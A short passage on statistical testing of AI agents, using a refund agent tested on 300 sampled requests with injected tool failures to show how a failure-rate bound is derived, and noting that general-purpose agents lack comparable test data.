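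A shop testing a refund agent can draw 300 requests at random from its records, insert tool failures at a stated rate and count the wrong payments. If it finds none, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent makes fewer than one wrong payment per hundred such requests, provided the agent behaves the same way outside the test. A 100-euro limit in the payment system caps the loss from each mistake. The developer of a general-purpose agent has no comparable records to draw from, because customers will choose the tasks, tools and permissions after the test.
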